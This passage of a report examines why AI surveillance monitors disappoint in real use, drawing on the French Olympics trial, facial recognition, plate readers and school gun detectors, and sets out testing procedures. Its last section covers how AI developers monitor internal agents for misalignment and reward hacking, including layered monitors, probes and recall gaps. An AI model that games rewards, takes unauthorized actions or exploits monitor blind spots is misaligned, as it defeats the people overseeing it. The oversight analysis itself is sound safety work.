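| New York | Gunfire | Confirmed alerts, known misses | Truth of unconfirmed alerts | Comptroller returned the renewal on procedural grounds |
| San José | Gunfire | Confirmed and false alerts | Misses | Recalibrated during the pilot |
| Chicago | Gunfire | Alerts that led to evidence of a gun crime | Truth of the other alerts | Dropped; city seeking a replacement |

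These systems can't be ranked by their percentages, which measure different things. Roseville's 71% refers to misread plates, New York's 13% to alerts that police could confirm, and the Met's 99.5% to all correct matches, whether or not they were useful.

Some outcomes are also provisional. Four days after news broke that the Los Angeles police were leaving Flock, the department said it was negotiating a new contract, according to Los Angeles Council District 13. Rogelberg (2026) reports that the department wants stronger privacy protections. In France, the Sénat found the trial's results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it. The Assemblée nationale has since examined a further experiment in the bill for the 2030 Winter Games.

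### Why the cases don't give an average failure rate

Most of these figures exist because someone was required to publish them or chose to investigate. A decree required the French evaluation, and San José requires its police to disclose accuracy data. Inspectors and auditors produced the numbers for Los Angeles, New York and Chicago. Roseville's misreads became public through records that Business Insider obtained, according to Carscoops. Flock supplies about 6,000 other communities, TechSpot reports, and few of them have published a comparable count.

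The resulting bias could make the published cases worse or better than average. Investigators go where there are complaints, which would make the cases worse. But a police force that can count its misreads keeps better records than one that can't, and it may also manage its cameras better. Good results can also be reported selectively. The claim that Essex Police had no false matches after resuming came from a company announcement.

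An incident database can't supply the missing rate, because it collects reports of concern rather than listing all deployments. For example, OECD's *Live Facial Recognition Trial Raises Privacy Concerns at London Tube Stations* (2026) covers the British Transport Police trial because of its potential for harm and reports no actual harm.

Selection also occurs within a single case. In the French trial, the Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers had not yet made the software part of their work, so their figures cover only the Paralympics. They had tried to detect falls during set-up, but the software confused people with objects of similar size, so they left fall detection out of live operation. SNCF did not use the software at stations where nobody could respond in time, or at stations near the Stade de France, which already had many officers. Its results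 therefore come from stations where the software had a better chance of being useful.

### Events a camera can see and events it must interpret

The French trial offers the best comparison between kinds of event because the Paris police, SNCF and RATP all used software from one supplier, Wintics, and counted false alerts separately for each kind. The percentages below come from the counts in the Comité d'évaluation's report.

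| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% |
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, 56 days at six events | 893 | 26% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, 56 days at six events | 629 | 67% |
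| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% |

Unlike intrusion, wrong-way movement and density, which depend on where people are and how they move, abandonment depends on whose bag it is. The software could not tell one person from another, so if a stranger stopped beside a bag after its owner left, it classified the bag as attended. It also raised false alerts when the owner was sitting down or wore clothes the color of the floor. It worked best when the space around the bag was empty, which is rare in a busy station.

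Detecting falls also requires judging intention, because people sometimes sit or lie down on purpose. The Comité d'évaluation judged fall detection very unsatisfactory, and in Cannes, another city in the trial, the software mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. TfL had more success at Willesden Green with a simpler trigger, a person on the floor for any reason. The system detected passengers who had fallen, rough sleepers at the entrances and people sitting with their legs over the platform edge, and staff had reason to check on all of them. Aggression detection could not be simplified in the same way, because raised arms are only a rough sign of aggression.

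Strict settings may explain some of the good results for crowds. Cannes set its density threshold so high that it had no density alerts during the film festival. RATP also set a high speed threshold for crowd surges, and its only surge alert came at a Taylor Swift concert before the Games. Operators rarely measured misses, so we can't tell how many dangerous crowds these settings would miss.

Even technically correct alerts were rarely useful. RATP's software raised 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, and staff passed 14 of them to the security control room. Only one of the 305 correct density alerts was operationally relevant, compared with two of the 42 correct alerts for abandoned objects. RATP said this was because its stations were full of security teams who could already see what was happening.

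The software also did better in metro and station corridors than in open spaces. The Comité d'évaluation attributes this partly to camera position, because false alerts fall when the camera is closer to its subject. RATP's cameras are generally no more than 2.7 meters above the ground. The Paris police had to mount some of theirs much higher, and from those positions the software struggled to count people in dense crowds. The sites also differed in lighting, crowds and staff, so this was not a controlled comparison.

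However, monitors were sometimes most useful on open ground. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, wind-blown branches, animals and insects set off many false alerts, but the only intervention that the Comité d'évaluation credits to the Paris police's system also took place there. The cameras covered a large area of an uninhabited island with no permanent patrols.

### Seven causes of the gap

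The cases show seven distinct reasons why a system that tests well can disappoint on site. They often occur together.

| Cause | Clearest case | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | French cameras set up in fine weather, then used in storms | Partly, if it copes with unfamiliar conditions |
| Low base rate | British Transport Police: one alert, a false one, in over 330,000 scans by June 2026 | It can cut false alerts but can't make wanted people appear |
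| A definition that misses what staff need | Willesden Green's accurate but unwanted litter alerts | Only if staff can explain what they need |
| Errors in reference lists | Los Angeles: plates read correctly on cars that weren't stolen | No |
| Thresholds set for workload | Cannes, after its film festival | Partly, because fewer errors allow a lower threshold |
| Equipment failure | Orlando's unusable pictures | Mostly not |
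| Human response | Oakland's shortage of officers for stolen-car alerts | Not if the alerts are correct |

**Distribution shift.** Conditions at the Gare du Nord changed after SNCF set up its monitor. Staff added furniture for the Games, and heavy rain left puddles. The software flagged both as abandoned objects, and operators had to switch some cameras off temporarily during the storms.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, measured the effect of moving a detector to a new scene. Rashidi tested four ready-made image models on four sets of campus and walkway footage. For each combination, Rashidi stored examples of normal frames from one set, then scored test frames by how far they were from the most similar stored examples. The average AUC was 70% when training and test footage came from the same set and 50%, no better than guessing, when they came from different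 sets. DINOv2, one of the models, had the best single result on familiar footage, 90%, but averaged 49% on unfamiliar footage.

This result probably exaggerates the problem for commercial products. The detector compared whole frames, so a new background alone could make an ordinary scene look strange, and Rashidi did not test models trained specifically for video. The reported 31,931 false alarms an hour are individual frames, about 89% of the frames in an hour of footage at ten frames a second. A detector guessing at random would raise about as many false alarms at the same recall. Still, the result shows why a high score on one set of cameras is a poor guide to performance on another, and why a stronger image model doesn't automatically help.

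**Thresholds and workload.** *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) lists choosing the sensitivity as one of the difficulties of deploying these systems. In Cannes, 17 cameras raised 37,194 alarms at the May 2024 festival, nearly 2,900 a day, and only one officer at a time was on duty to check them. Officers dealt with 25,639, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The city raised the alarm threshold for later events that year, and managers and officers called the improvement decisive. Officers had far fewer alerts to check, but the city did not measure how many more events the software missed.

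A similar effect may explain London's very low number of false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment. Its entries through August total about 2,370 alerts, of which officers confirmed 13 as false, even though the watchlists contained roughly 15,000 to 19,000 images. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2022 test, the software missed more known faces at that threshold than at the default of 0.60. The current software may do better, but the force's record has no column for misses.

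A better model can reduce false alerts without missing more real events, but a city that looks only at its alert count can't tell whether a drop came from a better model or a stricter threshold.

### Are these just old models and poor installations?

Supporters of the technology can fairly object that many of these systems were old or badly installed. Willesden Green's cameras had been in place for about 20 years, and Flock blames Roseville's errors on the city's unusual set-up. False alerts fell from 87.5% of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by South West Londoner. The 2020 figure may come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them false, but the fall is too large and the 2025 sample too big to dismiss the change as chance.

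It's harder to say how much of that improvement came from better models. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, false matches disappeared at a threshold of 0.64 without any change to the software. San José's improvement also followed recalibration.

The effect of the model is easier to separate from the effect of how it was used in the French trial. The models did not learn during use, and suppliers made only partial updates before the Games. Yet every operator found the system more useful over time, which the Comité d'évaluation attributes to better settings, more practice and closer work with suppliers. In Cannes, the software missed some police officers' guns at the festival but detected soldiers' guns at the Christmas market, after the city chose lower cameras and refined the settings. It still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

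So the part of the objection about poor installation is well supported, and a short trial can underestimate how well a system would work once staff learned to use it. But installation is also part of what a city buys. If a product needs better cameras than the city has, its results on those cameras are of little use to the city.

Newer models should prevent many of the visual errors. A model that recognizes a bench or a puddle won't report it as luggage, and today's best models see far better than those in the French trial. But cities may not be able to run the best models. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) notes that typical surveillance hardware and the need for quick alerts limit how much computation a model can use. The event detectors in these cases predate the best 2026 models, so the cases can't show how many visual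 errors would remain with those models.

SNCF's figures allow a rough estimate of what perfect vision would have changed. During the Olympics, SNCF had 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were technical errors, 81 correctly detected cleaning or maintenance equipment, and 21 were relevant. Removing every technical error would have raised the relevant share from 8% to 21%. A model that could follow an instruction to ignore cleaning equipment might also have removed most of the 81 equipment alerts.

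At RATP, the same calculation gives a much smaller gain. If the system had raised none of its 516 false alerts, the share of alerts worth passing to the control room would have risen only from 0.7% to 0.9%. (A better model might also have found relevant events that this one missed, but the counts don't include those.) Most of the remaining alerts were accurate reports from stations where security teams were already present. Similarly, a perfect plate reader would have prevented Roseville's misreads but not Los Angeles's alerts for cars that weren't stolen.

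## How to test a monitor before and after it goes live

A benchmark score is relevant to only some of the seven causes of disappointing field results. A city has to check for the others on its own cameras and with its own staff, before anyone relies on the alerts and again while the system is in use. Two incidents at American schools using gun-detection software from the Virginia company Omnilert show how much such a test has to cover. At the first school, staff recognized a false alert within two minutes, but police still drew their guns on a student. At the second, the software apparently never had a usable view of the gun.

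### Kenwood High School: an alert canceled in two minutes

Omnilert's software searches video from existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Company staff review the detections and forward some of them to the customer, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school system's safety staff then either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and others receive the same notifications, but only for awareness. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline for October 20, 2025:

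| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert from Kenwood High School |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

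Officers pointed their guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old with a crumpled bag of chips, then made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. When the officers looked at the picture from the alert, several concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon, WMAR reported.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news organization, reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Doing this on a phone could cause someone to miss the later text canceling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

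Omnilert's reviewers forwarded a false alert, which the software had scored as 90% likely to be a gun, according to a lawsuit by Allen and three other students. The school system's reviewers caught the mistake almost immediately and the alert was canceled, but a recipient who hadn't seen the cancellation called the police. Sending an alert to more people makes it less likely that everyone will overlook a real gun, but it also lets more people act on an alert that someone has already dismissed.

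The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations. Investigators could not verify that principals had received training before the launch because nobody provided attendance logs.

The investigation found that Omnilert's staff had filtered out 96% of the software's detections. They forwarded thousands of alerts over about two years, and fewer than 1% of these required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original detections required notifying the police. The students' lawsuit claims that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but as Matthews points out, some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. County councilman Julian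 Jones said the school system and police had given him examples in which the system helped prevent bad outcomes, though the joint statement doesn't include the number.

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias and noted that the software analyzes objects, not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more errors for one group than another, so settling the question would require comparing false-alert rates across racial groups.

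### Antioch High School: a gun outside the camera's view

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but did not detect his pistol.

District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. In a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting. Now he's suing the company*, Omnilert said instead that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that was pointing at another part of the room. The company also believed the gun had been concealed until the shooting.

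The district and the company both have an interest in the explanation, since the district chose the cameras and a wounded student is suing the company. They agree that the shooter's position kept the software from detecting the gun, but the difference between their accounts matters to other buyers. If he was too far away, a test at different distances could have revealed the limit, but no improvement to the model would have helped if the camera was pointing elsewhere.

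Omnilert also said the cafeteria camera later detected guns police had drawn, which showed the system was working. That is good evidence against a general breakdown, but it doesn't show whether the system would have detected a pistol at the shooter's distance and angle.

There was also very little time to respond, because the shooter fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria, according to the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department's *Antioch High School Shooting Case Investigative Update*. Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that its system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. The schools director, Adrienne Battle, said an alert probably wouldn't have made a difference, because officers responded within two minutes of the gun appearing (Tennessee Firefly's *Antioch High School students taking part in metal detection pilot program*).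 The district thought the software would be more useful against someone who walked the halls with a drawn gun. A buyer could test for that case, but should not describe the result as protection against school shootings in general.

### Define the event and the useful alert

A city should first write down what it wants to detect, where, and how staff will respond. It should include examples of doubtful cases, which for a gun detector might be a replica, a police officer's holstered pistol, and a phone held like a gun. Reviewers can then give each alert one of three labels: incorrect, technically correct but not useful, or operationally relevant. A replica in a school would probably be operationally relevant even though it can't fire.

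When defining the event a monitor should detect, the location matters as much as the object. At Antioch, the software failed to detect a gun in the cafeteria. That is a miss if the event is "a gun visible in the cafeteria", but not if it is "a gun visible to a camera running the software", because by Omnilert's account the gun wasn't visible to one. The supplier can reasonably answer for the second definition, but the school needs to know the software's recall under the first.

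Recall for the whole system is the product of several shares:

Recall in practice = share of events in view × share of those detected × share of those forwarded × share of those answered in time

Suppose 60% of events happen in view of a camera the software monitors, the software detects 95% of those, reviewers forward 95% of its correct detections, and staff respond in time to 90% of the alerts they receive. Staff then respond in time to about 49% of all events, although the supplier can truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate.

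### Set an alert budget before choosing a threshold

The city should next work out how many alerts staff can handle. If a supervisor can spare 30 minutes in an eight-hour shift and each alert takes 90 seconds to check and record, the supervisor can handle 20 alerts a shift, or two per camera with ten cameras. The city should also set a limit for the busiest hour, since 20 alerts during the evening rush are harder to handle than 20 spread over the shift.

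Alerts that send someone to the scene need a separate, much lower limit on false alarms. A false alarm that reaches armed police also puts the public at risk, so the limit cannot be based on staff time alone.

The city then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps alerts within the budget and measures how much the system misses at that setting. If it misses too much, the city can add staff, reduce the number of cameras or decide not to use the system. Cannes didn't measure misses when it raised its threshold.

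### Run it silently on site

The monitor should next run silently, as in TfL's planned shadow trial, while staff work as usual without seeing its alerts. Reviewers then label the alerts and compare them with incident reports, radio logs and emergency calls, which may include events the monitor missed.

A test run of about four weeks would cover weekdays, weekends and nights, but probably not every season. The city should include its worst camera positions and at least one unusually busy day. It should also record every interruption, since otherwise a camera that was offline for a week will look like a working camera that raised no false alerts.

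Someone outside the normal chain should still see alerts about immediate danger during the run, so that the city doesn't fail to act on a correct warning of someone on the tracks. These alerts should be rare enough not to distort the comparison.

The silent run gives a good estimate of the number of false alerts, but it usually can't measure recall for rare events. If someone brings a gun into a building only once every few years, four weeks without an alert could mean that the software works, that it misses guns, or that it wasn't running.

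### Stage events, and enough of them

A seeded test is the main way to measure misses for rare events. If a monitor missed 5% of staged events, its chance of detecting 59 in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A result of 59 out of 59 is therefore enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. For any other limit m, the number of trials needed with no misses is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), or roughly 3 / m when m is small

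| Staged events, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A supplier's demonstration with ten successes is thus compatible with a monitor that misses a quarter of events.

A test that allows no misses can also reject a good monitor. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of detecting all 59 events. If the city instead stages 93 events and allows one miss, it can still conclude that a monitor that passes has a miss rate below 5%, and the 1% monitor's chance of passing rises to 76%. These calculations hold only if the city sets the number of events and permitted misses beforehand, rather than adding trials until the result looks good.

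The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If one person walks past one camera 59 times on a sunny afternoon, that is closer to one trial than to 59 independent ones. Testers should choose locations, times and people at random and vary the lighting, clothing and crowd size. To measure coverage as well as detection, they should choose locations from the floor plan, not from the areas the cameras show.

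Even then, staged events may be easier to detect than real ones. Volunteers tend to hold the object in plain view and act out the whole event, while a real attacker may hide a gun until the last second. The installers may also have used the same people and movements to adjust the software, as TfL's team did at Willesden Green. Britain's face-matching volunteers were told not to look at their phones near the camera. The 5% limit therefore applies only to events like the staged ones, and the miss rate for real events could be higher however many trials the monitor passes.

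The supplier shouldn't know when tests will happen, and some of the people staging events should have had no part in setting up the system. For weapons, testers should use replicas in a closed building and tell police dispatchers in advance. After Kenwood, testers can't safely assume that a staged alert will reach only people who know it is a test.

Nashville's next purchase shows why alert counts can't replace staged events. The district tried Evolv's walk-through weapon scanners at Antioch. About 10% of students needed a second search and staff found no threats, Nashville Scene reported, and the school board approved the scanners for all its high schools at $1.25 million a year. The pilot measured how often students needed a second search, but it couldn't show how many weapons the scanners would miss, because no known weapon went through them. Evolv had already settled a case in which the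 Federal Trade Commission accused it of falsely claiming that its scanners could detect all weapons, according to Musa.

### Audit a random sample of what the monitor didn't flag

For common events, such as fare evasion or crowding, a city can use ordinary footage to estimate how many the monitor misses. It has people watch randomly chosen segments of the unflagged video without knowing what the monitor decided.

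Suppose there are 100,000 unflagged segments. Reviewers watch 1,000 of them and find two missed events. That is 0.2% of the sample, which suggests 200 misses in all. But two is a very small number to extrapolate from, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 720. If the monitor also raised 300 true alerts, the estimate of recall is:

| | Missed events | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 24 | 300 / 324 = 93% |
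| Best estimate | 200 | 300 / 500 = 60% |
| High end of the range | 720 | 300 / 1,020 = 29% |

If a city reported only "60% recall," readers wouldn't know that its monitor could be excellent or poor. Watching 10,000 segments and finding 20 misses would narrow the range for recall to roughly 49–71%. But if each segment lasts a minute, watching them at normal speed takes about 167 hours, compared with 17 for 1,000 segments.

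Even if the smaller sample contained no misses, the full set could still contain about 300, at 95% confidence, so recall could be as low as 50%.

Reviewers can save time by sampling more heavily from segments that scored just below the threshold. For example, they might watch 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged segments and 500 of the other 95,000. Each miss they find in the first group then counts as ten, and each miss in the second counts as 190. They can't skip the second group, because a model may give a very low score to an event it fails to recognize.

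When the supplier's staff filter the alerts, as Omnilert's do, testers need a separate sample of the detections those staff discard. If a reviewer dismisses a real gun, that counts as a miss for the school even if the software detected it.

A random audit is nearly useless for very rare events. If the monitor missed five events among the 100,000 segments, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. Testing a gun detector therefore requires staged events. For a fare gate, where evasion happens many times a day, an audit is better than staged events because it uses real passengers.

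### Test the response chain, including cancellations

The city should next send test alerts through the whole chain of people who would handle a real one. The test should measure how long each step takes, whether reviewers reach the right decision, and whether anyone acts without authority. It should include after-hours shifts, when Kenwood's alert followed a different route to the police.

Most drills only check that staff respond to a real threat. Kenwood shows the need for a second kind of drill, in which reviewers cancel an alert and the tester then asks every recipient whether the alert is still active. If only 14 of 15 recipients know it was cancelled, the drill has failed, because the other one can still call the police. The drill should also include someone who opens the original message ten minutes late.

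Design changes can make the result depend less on memory and training. The image itself could show the alert's current status, even when someone enlarges it. When an alert is canceled, the system could replace the linked video with a cancellation notice. Dispatchers could ask callers for an alert number and check the alert's status before telling officers that someone has a weapon. According to WMAR's account of the inspector general's report, the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, so police also need to see the alert's current status.

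The reviewers also need testing. Mixing in images whose contents are already known with their normal work can show how often they dismiss real guns and forward harmless objects. If nearly all the images they see are harmless, they may start dismissing alerts from habit, and a test made up mostly of guns wouldn't reveal this. The test guns should therefore be rare, even though collecting enough results then takes longer.

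### Watch for drift and agree when to stop

A monitor that passes its tests in June can fail in December, when the light changes and people wear heavier coats. Staff should therefore track alerts, precision and working hours for each camera. If a camera normally produces ten independent alerts a day, it would produce 20 or more by chance on about one day in 290. Real alerts often come in clusters, so the site's own records are a better basis for the warning level. An unexplained fall in alerts deserves as much attention as a rise. At Willesden Green, some alerts stopped appearing because a graphics processor had failed.

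Five staged events a month would give 60 a year, just enough to check for a 5% miss rate over the whole year. They would also reveal a complete failure within weeks. The city should run a larger test after a camera moves or the supplier updates the model, because earlier results may no longer apply.

The conditions for stopping belong in writing before launch, when nobody yet has a reputation to defend. They might be:

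- Alerts exceed the budget for two weeks in a row.
- The monitor fails a seeded test and fails again after the supplier has had one chance to fix it.
- A false or canceled alert leads to an armed response.
- The logs needed to calculate precision are missing for a month.

Stopping can mean suspending one trigger or returning to a silent run. If a false alert leads to an armed response, the city should suspend at least the automatic route to the police while it investigates, even if the overall error rate is within the agreed limit.

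The evaluation also has to finish well before the contract comes up for renewal. New York's police said they had run out of time to do an evaluation. If the city has the results six months before the renewal deadline, it can use them to negotiate or find another supplier.

An operator who wants to use the system for a new purpose should start again from the first step, with a new definition, alert budget and silent run. Some earlier results, such as camera uptime, may still apply, but recall and precision don't. A school that wants its gun detector to also report fights needs a new evaluation, even if the supplier offers the feature free with a software update.

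### Put the tests in the contract

A city can do most of this only if the supplier has to cooperate. The contract should settle at least the following:

| Term | What the city should require | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every alert with its score, time, label and recipients, plus camera outages, in a format the city can export | Los Angeles could trace officers' responses for only one of its three suppliers |
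| Definitions of error | Separate limits for misses and false alerts, and a rule for counting alerts nobody can confirm | New York's formula counted false alerts as successes |
| Independent testing | The right to test at any time, use outside experts and publish the results | The American Civil Liberties Union named Flock as refusing independent review |
| Known limits | The distances, angles, lighting and object sizes for which the supplier has evidence | Antioch's software may have been too far from the gun or pointed away from it |
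| Data ownership | City ownership of video, alerts and anything derived from them, with no sharing or reuse without approval | GE owned San Diego's processed traffic data |
| Exit | A way to switch off at once, recover the data and end payments after a failed test | San Diego couldn't cut power to its cameras without turning off the lights |

Payment should depend on both missed events and false alarms, so that the supplier can't gain by trading one for the other. The city should also own the test events and keep some of them secret, so that the supplier can't tune the product to pass.

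The wounded Antioch student sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on May 1, 2026, according to WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. One claim is failure to warn. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* explains that even if Omnilert's software worked as designed, the company could be liable for not disclosing known limits on camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has found these allegations true, but a buyer can avoid the uncertainty by asking the vendor for the limits before signing a contract.

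The Maryland suit, filed on November 17, 2026, also names the school system and the county as defendants (Eberhart (2026), *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). It accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That seems too broad, since the school system had a protocol and its safety staff followed it. The stronger criticism is that the protocol let someone else act on a canceled alert. The students want a court to halt use of Omnilert until the school system and police have adequate verification procedures and training, which is close to asking for a response-chain test.

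### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making such testing a legal duty. Providers of systems it classifies as high-risk must test them against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, state each system's accuracy in its instructions, and build in logging and human oversight. Deployers must monitor the systems in use and keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can make an exception for policing.

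The high-risk duties for uses such as biometrics and law enforcement were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A city has good reason not to wait for them, because the Act leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable error rates largely to the provider and doesn't require 59 staged events or a random audit of unflagged video. A detector that looks for bags or guns without identifying anyone may also fall outside the high-risk list.

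Under the Act, a buyer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. San Diego's switch from counting traffic to police work is the kind of change that could raise the question of whether this rule applies.

In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* recommends measuring a system's performance in conditions like those where it will operate, documenting its limits and having a way to shut it down. The silent run, the seeded test and the stopping rules fit these recommendations, but the framework is voluntary and does not specify sample sizes.

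Federal agencies have firmer rules, set out in two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office on using and buying AI. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test before deployment, monitor performance, train staff and stop using systems that don't comply, unless they obtain a waiver. The purchasing memorandum also covers data ownership, vendor lock-in and the agency's ability to keep evaluating the product. These rules don't bind a city buying cameras with its own money, but the city can copy the clauses and add the sample sizes and error limits they leave out.

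### The cost, and a version for a small city

Testing costs money and delays a system that might prevent harm. The full procedure would be excessive for a litter detector, whose mistakes waste a cleaner's time. If only large suppliers can afford the tests, a city may also get fewer and more expensive bids.

The cost of testing is easier to justify for a system that can send armed officers to a school. Suppose three people spend ten minutes on each of 59 staged events, two reviewers each watch 1,000 one-minute segments, and staff spend another 40 hours on labels and drills. That comes to a little over 100 hours, or about $5,000 at $50 an hour. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, according to Matthews. Testing each of the county's 165 schools separately would cost more than a year of that service, so a large district would have to test a random sample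 of schools and do shorter checks at the rest.

A small city could cut the work to about a week of staff time:

1. Write a one-page definition and set the alert budget.
2. Run the system silently for two weeks on the busiest cameras and the worst-placed ones.
3. Stage 29 varied events. If the monitor detects them all, its miss rate for such events is probably below 10%.
4. Hold two after-hours drills, one with a real alert and one with a canceled alert.
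5. Stage three events a month and review the results before renewing the contract.

For rare events, this version drops the random audit because a small one would find almost none of them. The city should instead compare the alerts with incident reports, keeping in mind that some incidents go unreported.

Neighboring cities could share the cost of testing a product's basic performance, particularly if they use similar cameras. Each city would still need its own silent runs because its streets differ from its neighbors'. It would also need its own drills, because a shared test can't show whether a particular principal or dispatcher will notice a cancellation.

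## What carries over to AI systems that watch other AI systems

AI developers face a version of the control-room problem. Their models hold more conversations and carry out more tasks than any staff could review, so developers use other AI systems to review them. Some of these monitors look for misuse, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack. Others look for misalignment, which here means model behavior that the developer did not intend. Misalignment is a bigger worry with agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves, running commands and editing files. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a colleague's work.

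*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how companies check the agents they use for their own research and engineering. A monitoring model reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. "Offline" means the monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first harmful action, though it may limit any further harm.

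### OpenAI's system, layer by layer

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. Probes need little enough compute to run on everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, comes with a clear internal signal that probes can detect efficiently in real time.

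Next, a reviewing model examines the agent's work. OpenAI's monitors can see the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. The remaining automated layers are an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the system assigns each problem a priority. It pages the security team for problems with the highest priority, and staff can stop the agent's work.

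As of September 2026, OpenAI had designed the first layer to have higher recall than the second. This is sensible because later layers can remove an early layer's false alerts but can't examine events it missed.

OpenAI introduced a similar system for customers when it released GPT-6 Astra that month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the system requires significant computing power and covers all outside use in which the model operates tools. This version works in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misalignment, so a false alert could interrupt a customer's work and take up a reviewer's time. OpenAI regards training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

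### What the companies publish

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of transcripts from internal coding agents. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level, according to Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, compared with the 55 that supervisors received at Willesden Green. In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

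A low number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring* objects that this is weak evidence of the monitor's reliability if employees notice only obvious cases. New York's count of missed shootings had the same weakness.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take. These are a form of seeded test. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag them, but *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. The paper asks companies to publish:

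- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also asks them to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the results mean little otherwise. OpenAI's later account, from October, describes further checks, including tests on recorded incidents and audits of current internal traffic.

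OpenAI has published some recall figures from staged tests. They range from close to zero to 100%, depending on the behavior and the monitor, so no single figure would describe the whole system.

None of these figures gives the share of live alerts that were wrong, and the paper doesn't recommend reporting it. Cities such as Roseville, by contrast, count wrong alerts but not misses. Precision should be easy for developers to calculate, at least for the alerts that people review.

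### How many alerts reach a reviewer

Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, of which 100 are seriously unauthorized. All the numbers here are invented. A first check that uses little compute catches 95% of the unauthorized actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A reviewing model then keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 2% of the false ones. An investigating agent keeps 95% of the remaining correct alerts and 5% of the remaining false ones.

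| Stage | Unauthorized actions | Harmless actions | Share that are unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Kept by the reviewing model | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Kept by the investigating agent and sent to a person | 81 | 100 | 45% |

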